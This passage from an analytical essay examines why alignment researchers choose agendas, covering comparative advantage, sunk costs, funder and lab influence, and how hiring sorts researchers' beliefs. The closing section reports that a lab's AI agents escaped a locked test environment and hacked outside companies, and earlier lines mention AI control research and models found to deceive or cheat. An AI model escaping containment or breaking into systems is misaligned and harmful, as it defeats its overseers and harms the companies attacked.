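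Wentworth seems to have been wrong about who was entering the field. In a reply under the post, someone from MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, wrote that only about 20% of its participants in the last four or so rounds were undergraduates. About half of the people it accepted were working professionals. Student groups also brought in fewer applicants than personal recommendations, posts on X, an online course, LessWrong or 80,000 Hours. MATS isn't the whole field, but these figures count against Wentworth's explanation. If many newcomers already have the technical background he asks for, and he still thinks most of them are streetlighting, a lack of skill can't be the main cause.

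The kind of skill may matter more than the amount. Wentworth explained in the comments that people usually see a way into a hard problem when it reminds them of something they already know and can borrow tools from. He wants physicists largely because they know a lot of applied mathematics. By the same reasoning, a machine-learning engineer and a mathematician will see ways into different problems.

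Ines, an invented engineer, could make 6 units of progress a year on interpretability or 1 on agent foundations. Marek, an invented mathematician, could make 2 on interpretability or 3 on agent foundations. If a unit of progress on agent foundations is worth *r* times as much as a unit on interpretability, Ines should work on interpretability as long as *r* is less than 6, and Marek should work on agent foundations as long as *r* is more than two thirds.

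If they agree that *r* is 2, they should therefore work on different things despite having the same beliefs. Economists call this comparative advantage, meaning that people should do what they are relatively better at. So skills can decide who works on what without anyone being irrational or dishonest.

Comparative advantage doesn't explain why engineers and mathematicians would also disagree about how hard alignment is, but their tools might. Ines can usually think of another experiment to run, so alignment looks to her like a long list of engineering jobs. Marek wants a proof that a system will stay safe as it becomes more capable. Nobody knows how to state that theorem, so he concludes that the problem is nowhere near solved. Both have noticed something real, but each may be mistaking how hard the problem is with their own tools for how hard it is in general. Their skills would then be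 a common cause of their work and their beliefs, like Hanna's training in neuroscience.

Wentworth is open to the same suspicion. He believes that alignment needs broad technical knowledge, and his own technical study was broad, although he has only an undergraduate degree. The critic who defended tractability read his argument mostly as a complaint that the average researcher doesn't share his taste for physics-style approaches. The suspicion also applies to MIRI, where Soares has criticized other researchers for missing the hard parts of the problem. As the critic understood it, MIRI's leaders thought around 2012 that several problems needed solving, but worked mostly on decision theory because it was the one they could best hire people for. If that is true, MIRI also chose its work partly by what was practical, even though its leaders thought alignment was very hard.

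Researchers can learn new skills. An engineer who spends three years learning mathematics to work on agent foundations is probably acting on a belief, because her existing skills favored other work. We can infer much less about why an engineer chose engineering work, whatever she believes.

### Sunk costs and escalation of commitment

The longer Ines works on interpretability, the better she gets at it and the more she has to lose by leaving. The skills she can still use are a reason to stay, and so is a reputation that gets people to read her next paper. The years she spent on earlier papers shouldn't affect her decision, because they are a sunk cost that she can't recover whether she stays or leaves.

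People often let sunk costs influence them anyway. Management researchers call it escalation of commitment when people keep investing in a failing project after a fresh assessment would favor stopping. Typically, they have already spent money, received bad news about the project, and must choose whether to continue. After more than 35 years of research had produced many proposed causes, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled the results of earlier studies and compared how well the rival theories did. Sunk costs are only one of the proposed causes. Others include being close to completing a project and attitudes to risk, both of which could affect an alignment researcher who thinks a breakthrough is near.

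Experiments find a sunk cost effect overall, but its size depends on the kind of decision. When people decide whether to use something they have already paid for, the effect weakens over time. A researcher with a long-running agenda is instead deciding whether to put more work into something unfinished, so we can't assume that her past work will influence her less as time passes. Older adults seem less prone to the effect than younger ones, so senior researchers may be somewhat less prone to it too.

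Alignment research also differs from the typical case because signs of failure are rarely clear. A manager can see that a product isn't selling, but if Ines's tool misses half of the deception that colleagues planted in a test model, she can say that it was only a first version, and she may be right. Such vague feedback probably leaves somewhat more room for escalation.

Staying with an old agenda can be the right choice. Suppose Ines makes 4 units of progress a year in interpretability. If she left to campaign for a slowdown, she would make 1 unit a year for two years while she learned the job, and 6 a year after that. Over *n* years, where *n* is at least 2, she would make 4*n* units by staying and 2 + 6(*n* − 2) = 6*n* − 10 by leaving, so leaving is better only if *n* is more than 5. If she expects the crucial decisions about AI within four years, she should stay, even though she might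 not choose interpretability if she were starting again. If she expects to have ten years, she would make 10 fewer units by staying, and staying to avoid throwing away eight years of papers would be escalation of commitment.

So her time horizon also matters, and an outsider who doesn't know it can't easily tell whether she is stuck. It helps to ask what someone with the same skills and reputation, but no emotional attachment to the old papers, would do. If that person would leave, Ines is probably staying because of her attachment to the papers.

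Failure can also push people towards change. In a study of how people judge regret, participants read about coaches whose teams had been doing badly. Most thought a coach who changed nothing would feel more regret than one who made a change, while 31% thought the opposite. A researcher whose agenda has publicly failed may therefore feel pressure to try something new, even if another attempt at the same problem would be more useful.

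Sunk costs have not always kept alignment researchers on an agenda. MIRI gave up its 2017 research program, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit, moved away from interpretability. According to the critic of Wentworth who defended tractability, Redwood moved because explaining enough of a model's thinking to solve alignment seemed too hard and other plans seemed viable. Redwood is now better known for AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned.

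These cases show that sunk costs don't always stop researchers from changing direction, but not how often they do. Both organizations were only a few years into the work they dropped, a much smaller investment than a whole career. We are also more likely to hear about people who quit, because they tend to say so, than about people who carry on for bad reasons. It also isn't obvious that leaving was the right decision in either case. The critic thought Redwood was right to leave because it had considered both tractability and relevance. But Redwood also gave up a problem that looked too hard for one that looked more feasible, as Alice did when she left ELK.

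## How far do employers and funders steer the work?

MIRI and Redwood could abandon an agenda because their own leaders had chosen it. Many researchers have less freedom. Managers decide which projects get staff and computing power, and grantmakers decide which proposals receive money for salaries. Both can change what a researcher works on without changing her beliefs about alignment.

### From a company's needs to a research topic

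Under Hanna's original estimates, a year of interpretability was worth 3.2 and a year of feedback training 1.1. If her lab then gives the feedback team enough engineers and computing power for each researcher there to get four times as much done, a year of feedback training is worth 4.4, and Hanna should switch to it. She should go back only if her probability that alignment is easy falls from 30% to below about 18%, with her other two probabilities keeping their ratio. The lab has changed her agenda without any argument about alignment, and she can honestly say she moved to lower the risk.

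Hanna is also limited to the jobs that exist. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes an alignment team that focuses on reinforcement learning. The new researcher will train models and help turn promising alignment methods into techniques for developing frontier models. The goals are models that follow users' intent, are well calibrated and report their own mistakes. All of this could reduce risk and would also make a better product. An optimist who thinks such work is enough and a pessimist who thinks it is better than nothing could both apply, and once hired they would do much the same work.

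Researchers depend on employers or funders for computing power because experiments on the largest models cost far more than a researcher can pay. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and set up a Superalignment team to work on it. Critics say the team never got its share, and OpenAI dissolved it in 2024. OpenAI technically had until 2027 to keep the promise, and a safety researcher at a lab thought it changed its mind because of the upheaval around its board. The episode shows that an agenda can end when a company's leaders lose interest, but it doesn't show that they lost interest because the work brought in no revenue.

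The same researcher thought that people who work on capabilities (what an AI system is able to do) care more about time than about computing power. In this account, they hate it when a safety review delays a release, but mind much less if an alignment team takes 5% of the computing power, and less still if the team works somewhere out of their way. If this is right, a company will accept some agendas more readily than others, for reasons that have little to do with how hard alignment is. Interpretability researchers can study a model while their colleagues build the next one, but a test that a model must pass before release can delay everyone.

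A critic replied that a safety team that never delays a release is only a public relations shield. The researcher answered that both sides can gain from the bargain if the alignment team does good work with the resources it gets. Their dispute depends partly on how hard alignment is. If it is moderately hard, a well-equipped team working in parallel may be enough. If it is extremely hard, the most useful thing a safety team could do might be to delay a release, which the bargain rules out.

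Product needs sometimes align with safety, as when a company has an obvious commercial reason to stop its models from helping a bioterrorist. But product needs do affect which methods companies use. Shah's advice to bring companies a solution in its simplest form reflects this, and a method that also makes the model more pleasant to use will win support well beyond the safety team.

Companies also control what their staff publish. Miles Brundage, who had worked on safety and policy at OpenAI since its early years, cited limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving in 2024. A researcher who expects her employer to block a paper may never start the project. Companies can also influence researchers without formal rules. In *What just happened?*, a former OpenAI researcher recalls voting down a forum post about the alignment community's reluctance to criticize AI companies, probably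 out of fear that the community would alienate OpenAI.

### Does OpenAI favor safety work that raises capabilities?

In one online argument, a critic claimed that safety teams at most labs mainly exist to make the public less afraid and models less disobedient. Another participant called this very false of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and fairly false of OpenAI. The critic replied that Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, had said the company strongly favors safety work that also increases capabilities, but granted that the other two labs might do somewhat better. Neither side offered a count of projects.

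Gao's own work doesn't fit the simple version of the claim. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he defends trying to fully understand how neural networks work, even though less ambitious approaches bring more immediate value. In the comments on the post, he said this was his personal opinion, not necessarily the view of OpenAI's interpretability team. He counts his group's recent work on simpler, sparser networks as progress towards that goal, so OpenAI pays for at least some safety research with no quick benefit to its products. A company can still favor one kind of work while tolerating another, so both statements attributed to Gao may be true.

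*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on whether AGI goes well. The team chooses problems by comparative advantage and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for what it cares about. This should suit its employer, since results come sooner and are easier to use. However, the team gives research reasons for the shift and urges academics to follow, so it must think the argument holds even for researchers with no product to improve.

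The team may have learned from disappointing results, or it may be generalizing from its own situation. It would help to know whether interpretability researchers at universities, who saw the same results, moved in the same direction at about the same time. If only researchers at companies moved, the employer would be the more likely cause.

The best evidence for the claim about OpenAI is historical and comes from *What just happened?*, by a former OpenAI researcher. Around 2018, Paul Christiano and others had theories of scalable oversight. Christiano's was iterated amplification, which combines many copies of a system that imitates people into a more capable one that should still be safe. But the engineering he and his colleagues did was RLHF, which led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The former researcher thinks a far-sighted person who cared only about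 capabilities would have done much the same.

WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, is a similar case. The former researcher remembers John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, presenting it as an alignment project because models that can look things up should be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined on that basis. ChatGPT later inherited much of WebGPT's code. The researchers could build the forerunner of a hugely popular product without becoming more optimistic about alignment, since they could still believe that dishonest models were a serious problem.

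Christiano's own views didn't steer the company much either. The former researcher understands that Christiano opposed the plan to build ever larger language models for alignment research, but can find no public criticism of OpenAI by him from his time there. Outsiders could have taken his presence as a sign that he agreed with the plan.

Christiano disputes some of this, arguing that RLHF mattered little for ChatGPT's success, and that avoiding it would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change. The former researcher replies that OpenAI's own raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained with feedback to one with 175 billion, and that the argument for making progress now to avoid a jump later could justify speeding up almost anything. This is a good objection, but it doesn't show that Christiano's argument was insincere,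 or that he would have done different work at a university. The former researcher is also writing in retrospect, and now regards the whole approach as a failure.

To establish that OpenAI has this bias, someone would need a list of the safety projects its staff proposed, including the rejected ones. Outside judges could then rate how much each would help safety and capabilities. The claim would hold if, among projects rated equally good for safety, those that also helped capabilities regularly got more staff and computing power. Published papers can't settle this, because rejected proposals usually don't result in papers.

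### The funders outside the labs

Researchers outside frontier labs are free from product needs, but they still need money. The forum post *Who Aligns the Alignment Researchers* argues that any organization doing safety research has an incentive to take up capabilities research, because far more capital is available for it. The post's example is Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in January 2023. That is more than 200 times what Open Philanthropy, probably the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, spent on safety that year, which Stephen McAleese estimated at about $46 million in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023, later updated). Most of Microsoft's money was never meant for safety, but an organization that needs to train very large models can't rely on grants.

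Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, probably still decides a large share of the grants for AI safety research, although government money has begun to reduce its influence. It mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Early in 2025 it announced plans to spend roughly $40 million on technical safety research within five months, almost as much as it had given to all AI safety work in 2023. Smaller sources include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and, since 2025, an alignment program at the UK's AI Security Institute that started with about £15 million.

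Concentration matters because funders make mistakes, and when there is only one funder, no other can correct them. Suppose any given funder has a 30% chance of backing a good but unusual agenda. If five funders judge independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If there is only one funder, or if there are five but four copy the largest, the chance is 30%. It therefore depends on the number of independent judgments, which may be much smaller than the number of funders.

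Critics often accuse grantmakers of preferring legible work, meaning work whose success an outsider can easily judge. One critic thought that safety funding had leaned heavily towards technical research in recent years, probably because its results are easier to measure. The critic suggested that this produced steady, measurable progress on work that would do little to prevent a disaster, but admitted that vague, ambitious projects also have an appeal because they can't obviously fail.

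Researchers disagree about how well today's funders judge alignment research. Wentworth thinks they usually understand alignment well enough to pick out useful projects, and he worries far more about government money. He argues that politicians can't judge the research themselves, so they would rely on whoever counts as an expert, and a flood of useless projects would soon shape what counts as expertise. He would rather have no funding than public funding. Another researcher replied that private grantmakers already rely mostly on superficial markers and seldom look deeply into technical details. They also pointed to pure mathematics in France, where the state pays for many permanent posts and mathematicians have won 13 of 66 Fields Medals (the field's most famous prize), against 15 for the much larger United States.

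Alignment theory is harder to evaluate than mathematics, though. Other mathematicians can check a proof, but a theorem about alignment can be correct and still have nothing to do with real AI systems. Permanent posts might still help alignment theorists, because they let people work for years on something that no grantmaker knows how to evaluate.

Grantmakers may fund experiments for reasons other than legibility. One who thinks alignment is moderately hard should mostly fund experiments on current models. In that case a belief about difficulty does drive the field's agenda, but the belief is the grantmaker's, and the researchers may disagree with it. To show that grantmakers favor experiments because they are legible, a critic would need cases in which they thought two proposals equally promising and chose the one that was easier to assess. Old application files might contain such cases,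 but a list of successful grants wouldn't be enough because it leaves out the reasons for the choices.

### Do funders pay for alarm?

Critics have also accused funders of rewarding people who make AI sound dangerous. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Half of them gave a probability of 5% or more that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers suggested the survey leaned towards alarm, partly because AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism.

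Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions assumed that AI was an existential threat. Some questions asked respondents to suppose that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against existential risk from AI, and that her colleagues' beliefs about the risk varied more than people think.

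Few of the respondents depend on these funders for their careers, so the accusation has to be about the questions or about who chose to answer. AI Impacts could easily test the questions by having a skeptic such as Dietterich write a second version and randomly assigning respondents to one of the two. If the answers were similar, the wording would not explain the respondents' alarm. If they differed, critics would still need to show that money was the reason for the wording, for example by finding that a similar group without such funding would have asked different questions.

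Nonresponse bias is harder to deal with. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, and roughly one in seven took part. The share of all invitees who would give 5% or more could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the people who didn't respond would, to 93%, if all of them would. Neither extreme is plausible, but Dietterich's refusal shows one way the survey could be missing skeptics.

Safety researchers face a similar accusation, that their job security and status depend on the risk being high. Others answer that someone who wanted to be rich and famous would be unlikely to choose AI safety, that people with these skills can easily find other jobs, and that AI companies gain from playing the risk down. Since incentives could explain bias in either direction equally well, we can't tell who is biased until someone measures how large the incentives are.

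A MIRI staff member has offered the organization's history as a counterexample. Peter Thiel, the technology investor, was MIRI's first big donor. According to this account, he liked MIRI because he thought its people were optimistic about technology, and he stopped giving within a few years because he found them too gloomy. The staff member also doubted that MIRI had more money than it would have had as an optimistic organization, or that becoming more openly pessimistic between 2020 and 2023 brought in any money.

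The Thiel episode is useful evidence because it is the opposite of what we'd expect if alarm simply attracted money. But it involves a single donor, and MIRI is our only source for his reasons. The larger claim compares MIRI with a hypothetical, optimistic MIRI. MIRI's financial accounts from before and after 2020 would help test that claim, especially alongside those of similar organizations whose tone didn't change, though ChatGPT's success changed everyone's prospects partway through that period.

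An organization with donors who share its pessimism may lose them if it becomes less pessimistic, even if pessimism didn't help it raise money at first. An optimistic organization whose backers expect alignment to be solvable is in the same position, so a fair test would look at what happened to the income of both kinds when they changed their minds.

The staff member guessed that by 2023 effective altruism rewarded medium-sized estimates of AI risk, because people with very low estimates seemed not to take the problem seriously and people as worried as MIRI seemed extreme. This would fit what funders pay for. The case for technical work is strongest if alignment is moderately difficult, so applicants have reason to sound worried about AI but fairly hopeful about alignment. An applicant can therefore gain financially from alarm about the risk and lose from pessimism about difficulty. Funders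 could check this in their own records by comparing the success rates of equally strong applicants with low, medium and high estimates of risk and of difficulty.

### Evidence from other sciences

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers measured how readily scientists change topics for money. He used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. The NIH runs open competitions, in which scientists propose their own topics, and others for work on topics it has chosen. Myers compared the chosen topics with scientists' earlier research and looked at who applied. He used the size of the grant needed to attract scientists to topics far from their usual work as a measure of their reluctance to switch.

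He found that even a fairly small change of direction, one standard deviation on his measure of distance between topics, took a substantial amount of money. But targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

If alignment researchers are similar, funders can't easily get established researchers to change agendas by paying them. A funder who wanted 6 units of progress on agent foundations could pay Ines, the engineer, for six years or Marek, the mathematician, for two. Funding Marek is cheaper than redirecting Ines, so we should expect funders to steer the field mostly through whom they pay to enter and stay.

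Still, alignment researchers are probably easier to redirect than the scientists Myers studied. Many are early in their careers, and a new project often needs new code, whereas a biologist would need a new laboratory. Medical scientists who dislike an announced topic can apply to open competitions instead, but an alignment researcher rejected by the largest funder may have few other places to apply. The study doesn't cover employers, who can reassign people without holding a competition.

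Medical researchers have studied a different question, whether the source of funding affects the findings. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a review for Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical evidence, Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by sponsor. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favorable results on how well the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable conclusions overall (1.19 to 1.51). So if 50 of every 100 other studies reached favorable conclusions, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

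Standard checks of study quality didn't explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of them, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Companies might also sponsor trials of treatments that are more likely to work, so the gap may not all be bias.

The closest parallel in alignment is a lab reporting how well its own models behave, as in the automated audits behind Leike's optimism. The lab chooses the test, the model and what to publish, much as a drug company can choose the dose and the rival treatment. The parallel is weaker for other alignment research. A drug company rarely gains from showing that its product is dangerous, but labs have often published evidence that their own models deceive or cheat. Such findings can show that a lab is careful, help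 it fix the product, and support its case that safety research needs more money.

The review also measured only studies' conclusions, which can differ from what the scientists believed. An alignment researcher can write a favorable paper about her employer's model and privately remain a pessimist. The review does not address whether her pay or ownership stake would gradually change her mind. A comparison like Cochrane's would be possible in alignment if outside evaluators and the labs' own teams tested the same models for the same faults. If the labs' reports were regularly more reassuring, readers would have a rough idea of how much to discount them.

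## Do frontier labs select researchers who already think alignment is tractable?

A lab that can hire researchers who already agree with it doesn't need to change their minds or their projects. This kind of filtering filled Hanna's lab with people who think as she does.

### Three gates

Beliefs about alignment difficulty could affect who applies for alignment jobs at frontier labs, who gets hired, and who stays.

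The first selection happens when people decide whether to enter the field. A student who thinks alignment is trivial has little reason to spend a career on it, and one who thinks it is hopeless may do something else or campaign against AI. Suppose 100 people study the problem for a month. Twenty of them give a 5% chance that it is tractable, ten give 95%, and the other 70 give 50% on average. The average for all 100 is 45.5%, but if only the 70 go into research, the average in the field is 50%. The 30 who left also stop writing about alignment, so newcomers mostly read arguments by people who thought it was worth trying.

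Hiring depends on applicants as well as labs. Someone who thinks frontier labs are making a catastrophe more likely probably won't apply. If she does, an interviewer might ask about her views on risk, or prefer a candidate who is excited about the company's plans.

After that, people decide whether to stay. A researcher may resign because she has grown uneasy about the company or because her project never gets any engineers.

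Each gate can also work the other way. An optimist may think an alignment team is unnecessary and join a product team instead. A pessimist may apply to a lab because she thinks the danger is there, and stay because she thinks her replacement would care less. So we can't tell by reasoning alone which way the gates sort people, or how strongly.

### How big a gap could sorting produce?

Suppose researchers' estimates of the chance that alignment is tractable are spread evenly from 10% to 90%, because people outside that range never entered the field. If labs hire everyone above 50%, their staff average 70% and everyone else averages 30%. A survey would find a 40-point gap, even though working at a lab made nobody more optimistic.

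But labs can't hire every optimist. Suppose they have room for 15% of the field and pick at random from the people above 50%. Their staff still average 70%, but the rest of the field averages 46% because most of the optimists work elsewhere.

A strict cutoff is also unrealistic. Suppose instead that people above 50% are twice as likely as the others to apply, 1.25 times as likely to get an offer if they do, and 1.2 times as likely to still be there three years later. Together, these make them three times as likely to be on staff after three years, so three quarters of the labs' staff would come from the optimistic half.

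| How the labs fill their places | Average among lab staff | Average among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| They hire everyone above 50% | 70% | 30% |
| They hire 15% of the field, all from above 50% | 70% | 46% |
| They hire 15% of the field, three quarters of it from above 50% | 60% | 48% |

In the last row, no single gate seems to filter much. An interviewer who makes offers to 25% of the optimists and 20% of the pessimists would hardly notice the difference, but after three gates the gap is still 12 points.

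The average for the whole field is 50% in every row, because sorting changes where people work, not what they believe. If the entire field becomes more hopeful, something else must explain it, such as new evidence, different people entering the field, or people changing their minds because of their jobs. Sorting can still change what outsiders hear. If half of the researchers whom journalists quote work at labs, the average opinion the journalists report in the last case is 54%.

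### A convenient safety view

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth imagines how the sorting might start at the top. A fictional chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to AGI but also needs a safety strategy, perhaps for political cover, or perhaps because he is honestly worried but bad at noticing his own rationalizations. He consults two safety thinkers. Eliezer says alignment is very difficult and can't be combined with racing, while Paul's view might, on a loose reading, allow that racing is sometimes good. Sam adopts Paul's view as the company's official position, and the version that spreads among his staff is even more favorable to racing than what Paul believes.

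Wentworth's characters are obviously named after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Yudkowsky and Christiano, though he joked that he had chosen the names for no particular reason. In the story, Sam selects an idea, and he is the only person who may be rationalizing. His choice then filters researchers, since those who find the official view plausible will want to work for Sam and those who side with Eliezer won't.

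The story is hypothetical, and Wentworth offered no evidence that any company chose its safety view this way. Sam would have made the same choice if he had weighed both arguments fairly and found Paul's better. One part does resemble the history of OpenAI, where a former researcher remembers Christiano opposing a plan that his presence seemed to endorse. The critic agreed that labs have real incentives to think alignment is easy, despite thinking that Wentworth was mostly complaining about other people's taste in research.

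A 2025 essay, *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, applies similar reasoning to ordinary staff. In its example, a company must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. A company that cared only about money would take the gamble, because the end of the world is financially no worse for it than bankruptcy. Its employees might all refuse if they knew the risk was 10%. But people's estimates of the risk vary, and if the company hires only those whose estimates are low enough, its whole staff will sincerely support the gamble.

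The essayist expected most mechanisms like this to arise without anyone planning them, because companies whose habits help their profits tend to do better. A commenter added that the filter could be part of a vague judgment about "culture fit", or that optimism could go together with some other quality the company wants. The same commenter warned that such an explanation is hard to refute, because whenever a study found no filter, a critic could say that the real one was more indirect.

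The essayist didn't claim to know how much any of this matters at real companies, and acknowledged that the overall effect might even favor responsible behavior.

### What an insider reports

In a reply to the essay, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, called selective hiring "very real". In his experience, many people who take extinction risk seriously refuse to join OpenAI, and people who care a lot often become very stressed and leave. He guessed that the vast majority of his colleagues don't take existential risk from AGI seriously.

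By Gao's account, the company does little deliberate selection for beliefs about alignment. He knew of only one person who had arguably lost their job for acting on beliefs about existential risk, and the circumstances were complicated. He said worried people mostly left because they felt sidelined. He also confirmed a remark that a critic had attributed to him, that alignment projects get a big boost if they will improve capabilities or prevent an embarrassing failure in a current product. A researcher whose agenda does neither may therefore get fewer resources and eventually leave, even if nobody objects to her beliefs.

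Gao also wrote that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there. If so, at least half of its staff at any time had joined within the past year. The mix of beliefs at such a company depends mostly on who joins, because far fewer people leave and the job has had little time to change new employees' beliefs.

This is one employee's guess about how worried people are, not how difficult they think alignment is. Someone can be very worried about AI and still think alignment is tractable, as many people on safety teams probably do. Gao was also describing the whole company, and he thought most people there, as elsewhere, had no strong beliefs about where their work was heading. An engineer who never thinks about extinction is better described as having no view of alignment than as being optimistic about it.

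Labs may therefore select alignment researchers quite differently from other employees. People have little reason to join an alignment team if they aren't worried about the problem, or to expect success there if they think it is hopeless. We should expect lab alignment teams to be more worried than their colleagues in other departments, but more hopeful than outsiders who refuse to apply.

Trust in a company could affect who joins it more than worry or hope about alignment does. Another commenter wrote that employees often think their company's survival lowers the risk, because a leading company can push for good policies and take cheap precautions that a rival would skip. A pessimist about alignment who believes this has a good reason to take the job. The commenter found it worrying that people at so many companies believe it, since they can't all be working at the most responsible one.

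### Sorting among other scientists

Research on other sciences also suggests that scientists who go into industry differ from academics before they start work. In *A taste for science*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) surveyed more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering. Students who preferred a career in industry had a weaker "taste for science", meaning a weaker desire for independence, publication, recognition from other scientists and basic research. They cared more about salary and access to resources and were more interested in work closer to practical use.

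Roach and Sauermann surveyed people who were still students, so an industrial job can't have caused these differences. A survey of industrial scientists would probably find the same differences, but researchers might attribute them to the employers. However, Roach and Sauermann measured which careers students preferred, not which jobs they got, and they asked about tastes, such as a taste for basic research, which can't be wrong in the way a belief about alignment can.

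But sorting people by taste could still sort them by belief. Suppose 60% of researchers who love large experiments think alignment is tractable, compared with 40% of other researchers. If a lab hired only people who love large experiments, 60% of its staff would think alignment is tractable, even if no interviewer asked about it. A taste for resources probably does bring alignment researchers to labs. Many worrying behaviors don't appear in small models, so some technical work is much harder without access to the largest ones.

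Career preferences also change before anyone takes a job. In *The declining interest in an academic career*, Roach and Sauermann (2017) followed doctoral students at 39 American research universities through their training. They found that 55% stayed interested in an academic career, 25% lost interest entirely and 15% had never been interested. If alignment researchers' beliefs change similarly during training, asking them about alignment's difficulty just before their first lab job would rule out the job as the cause of their beliefs, but not the mentors and training programs that prepared them for it.

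### Does most of the field's talent work at the labs?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in a comment under his essay *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* (2026) that the field's general sense of how hard alignment is comes to a large extent from the incentives that labs face. He reasoned that, weighted by talent, more than half of the people in AI safety work at frontier labs. He would have preferred several existing fields to study the problem in their own ways, even with worse tools, because they would be harder for one set of interests to capture.

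Habryka's claim goes beyond sorting, since incentives can also affect what people publish and come to believe. He offered it as his own impression and gave no figures.

The share is much lower by headcount alone. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. That makes 90 of about 600 people in technical safety, or 15%. These figures are intuitive guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. Some readers thought the lab figures were too low, and the person who compiled them agreed that they might be. But doubling them would raise the labs' share to only 26%.

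For the labs to have half of the talent, each of those 90 people would have to count for nearly six people elsewhere, or for nearly three if the true number is 180. This is possible, because some researchers achieve far more than others and labs can afford to hire them. But Habryka didn't explain how to measure talent. People tend to rate researchers who share their approach more highly. A researcher will also produce more impressive papers at a lab than she would have elsewhere, because she has better models and more computing power, so some of her apparent talent may be due to those resources.

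An April 2026 post, *Have we already lost*, goes further, claiming that Anthropic alone now employs a majority of the field's talent, up from a plurality in 2024. The post doesn't treat this as clearly bad, but warns of the consequences if Anthropic is wrong about key questions or reasons in ways that suit its profits or status. One reader called it an exaggeration to say that the field hardly exists outside Anthropic, and another thought this was plausible for technical work but false for governance. By the 2025 headcount, each of Anthropic's 40 people would have to count as much as about 14 people elsewhere in the field for Anthropic to have a majority. The company has probably hired many more since, but a weight anywhere near that would need some evidence.

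Habryka's share is much easier to reach if we also count people who work on RLHF and similar methods, of whom Arb estimates there are 500 or more. If nearly all of them work at frontier labs and none are in the 2025 table, the labs employ 590 of about 1,100 people, or 53%, without weighting for talent.

People disagree about whether the 500 count as working on alignment. In the comments on *PSA: Almost nobody is working on alignment*, one reader complained that any contact with frontier models seemed to disqualify a person. Another replied that people who write better instructions for today's models aren't meaningfully working on the alignment of the systems that matter most. An optimist about RLHF would probably include the 500 and a pessimist would leave them out, so people who disagree about how hard alignment is will also disagree about how much of the field works at the labs.

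### The staff letter

Labs do employ people who are openly worried, such as Hubinger at Anthropic, which would be hard to explain if labs filtered strictly for optimism. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A Google DeepMind researcher who goes by Xerxes wrote that people can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

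Carroll and Xerxes were explaining why they had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees of frontier AI companies. It came out on July 28, 2026, with 1,134 signatures, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By August 2 it had 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Olah, Leike and Kaplan.

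The letter warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow frontier AI development, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now.

People who sign take this danger seriously enough to want a way to slow down, but their signatures are much weaker evidence of how hard they think alignment is. Someone who thinks researchers could solve alignment in ten years but not in two has an excellent reason to sign. Someone who thinks no technique will ever be ready would also want a way to stop, and someone who mainly fears misuse could sign without any view on alignment.

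In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praised the letter for letting people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Soares criticized this vagueness. He suspected that readers would take "address emerging risks" to mean trouble with current models, while signatories had in mind AI systems that replace humanity. He also thought that the phrase "develop security measures" made the problem sound tractable with normal techniques. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording on emerging risks was deliberately ambiguous but thought it was the right choice. Because people with very different beliefs could sign, the letter doesn't show which beliefs its signatories hold.

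The timing is another reason for caution. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Even Altman seemed shaken. People may have signed because of this incident after years of optimism, in which case their signatures are weak evidence of what they believed when they were hired.

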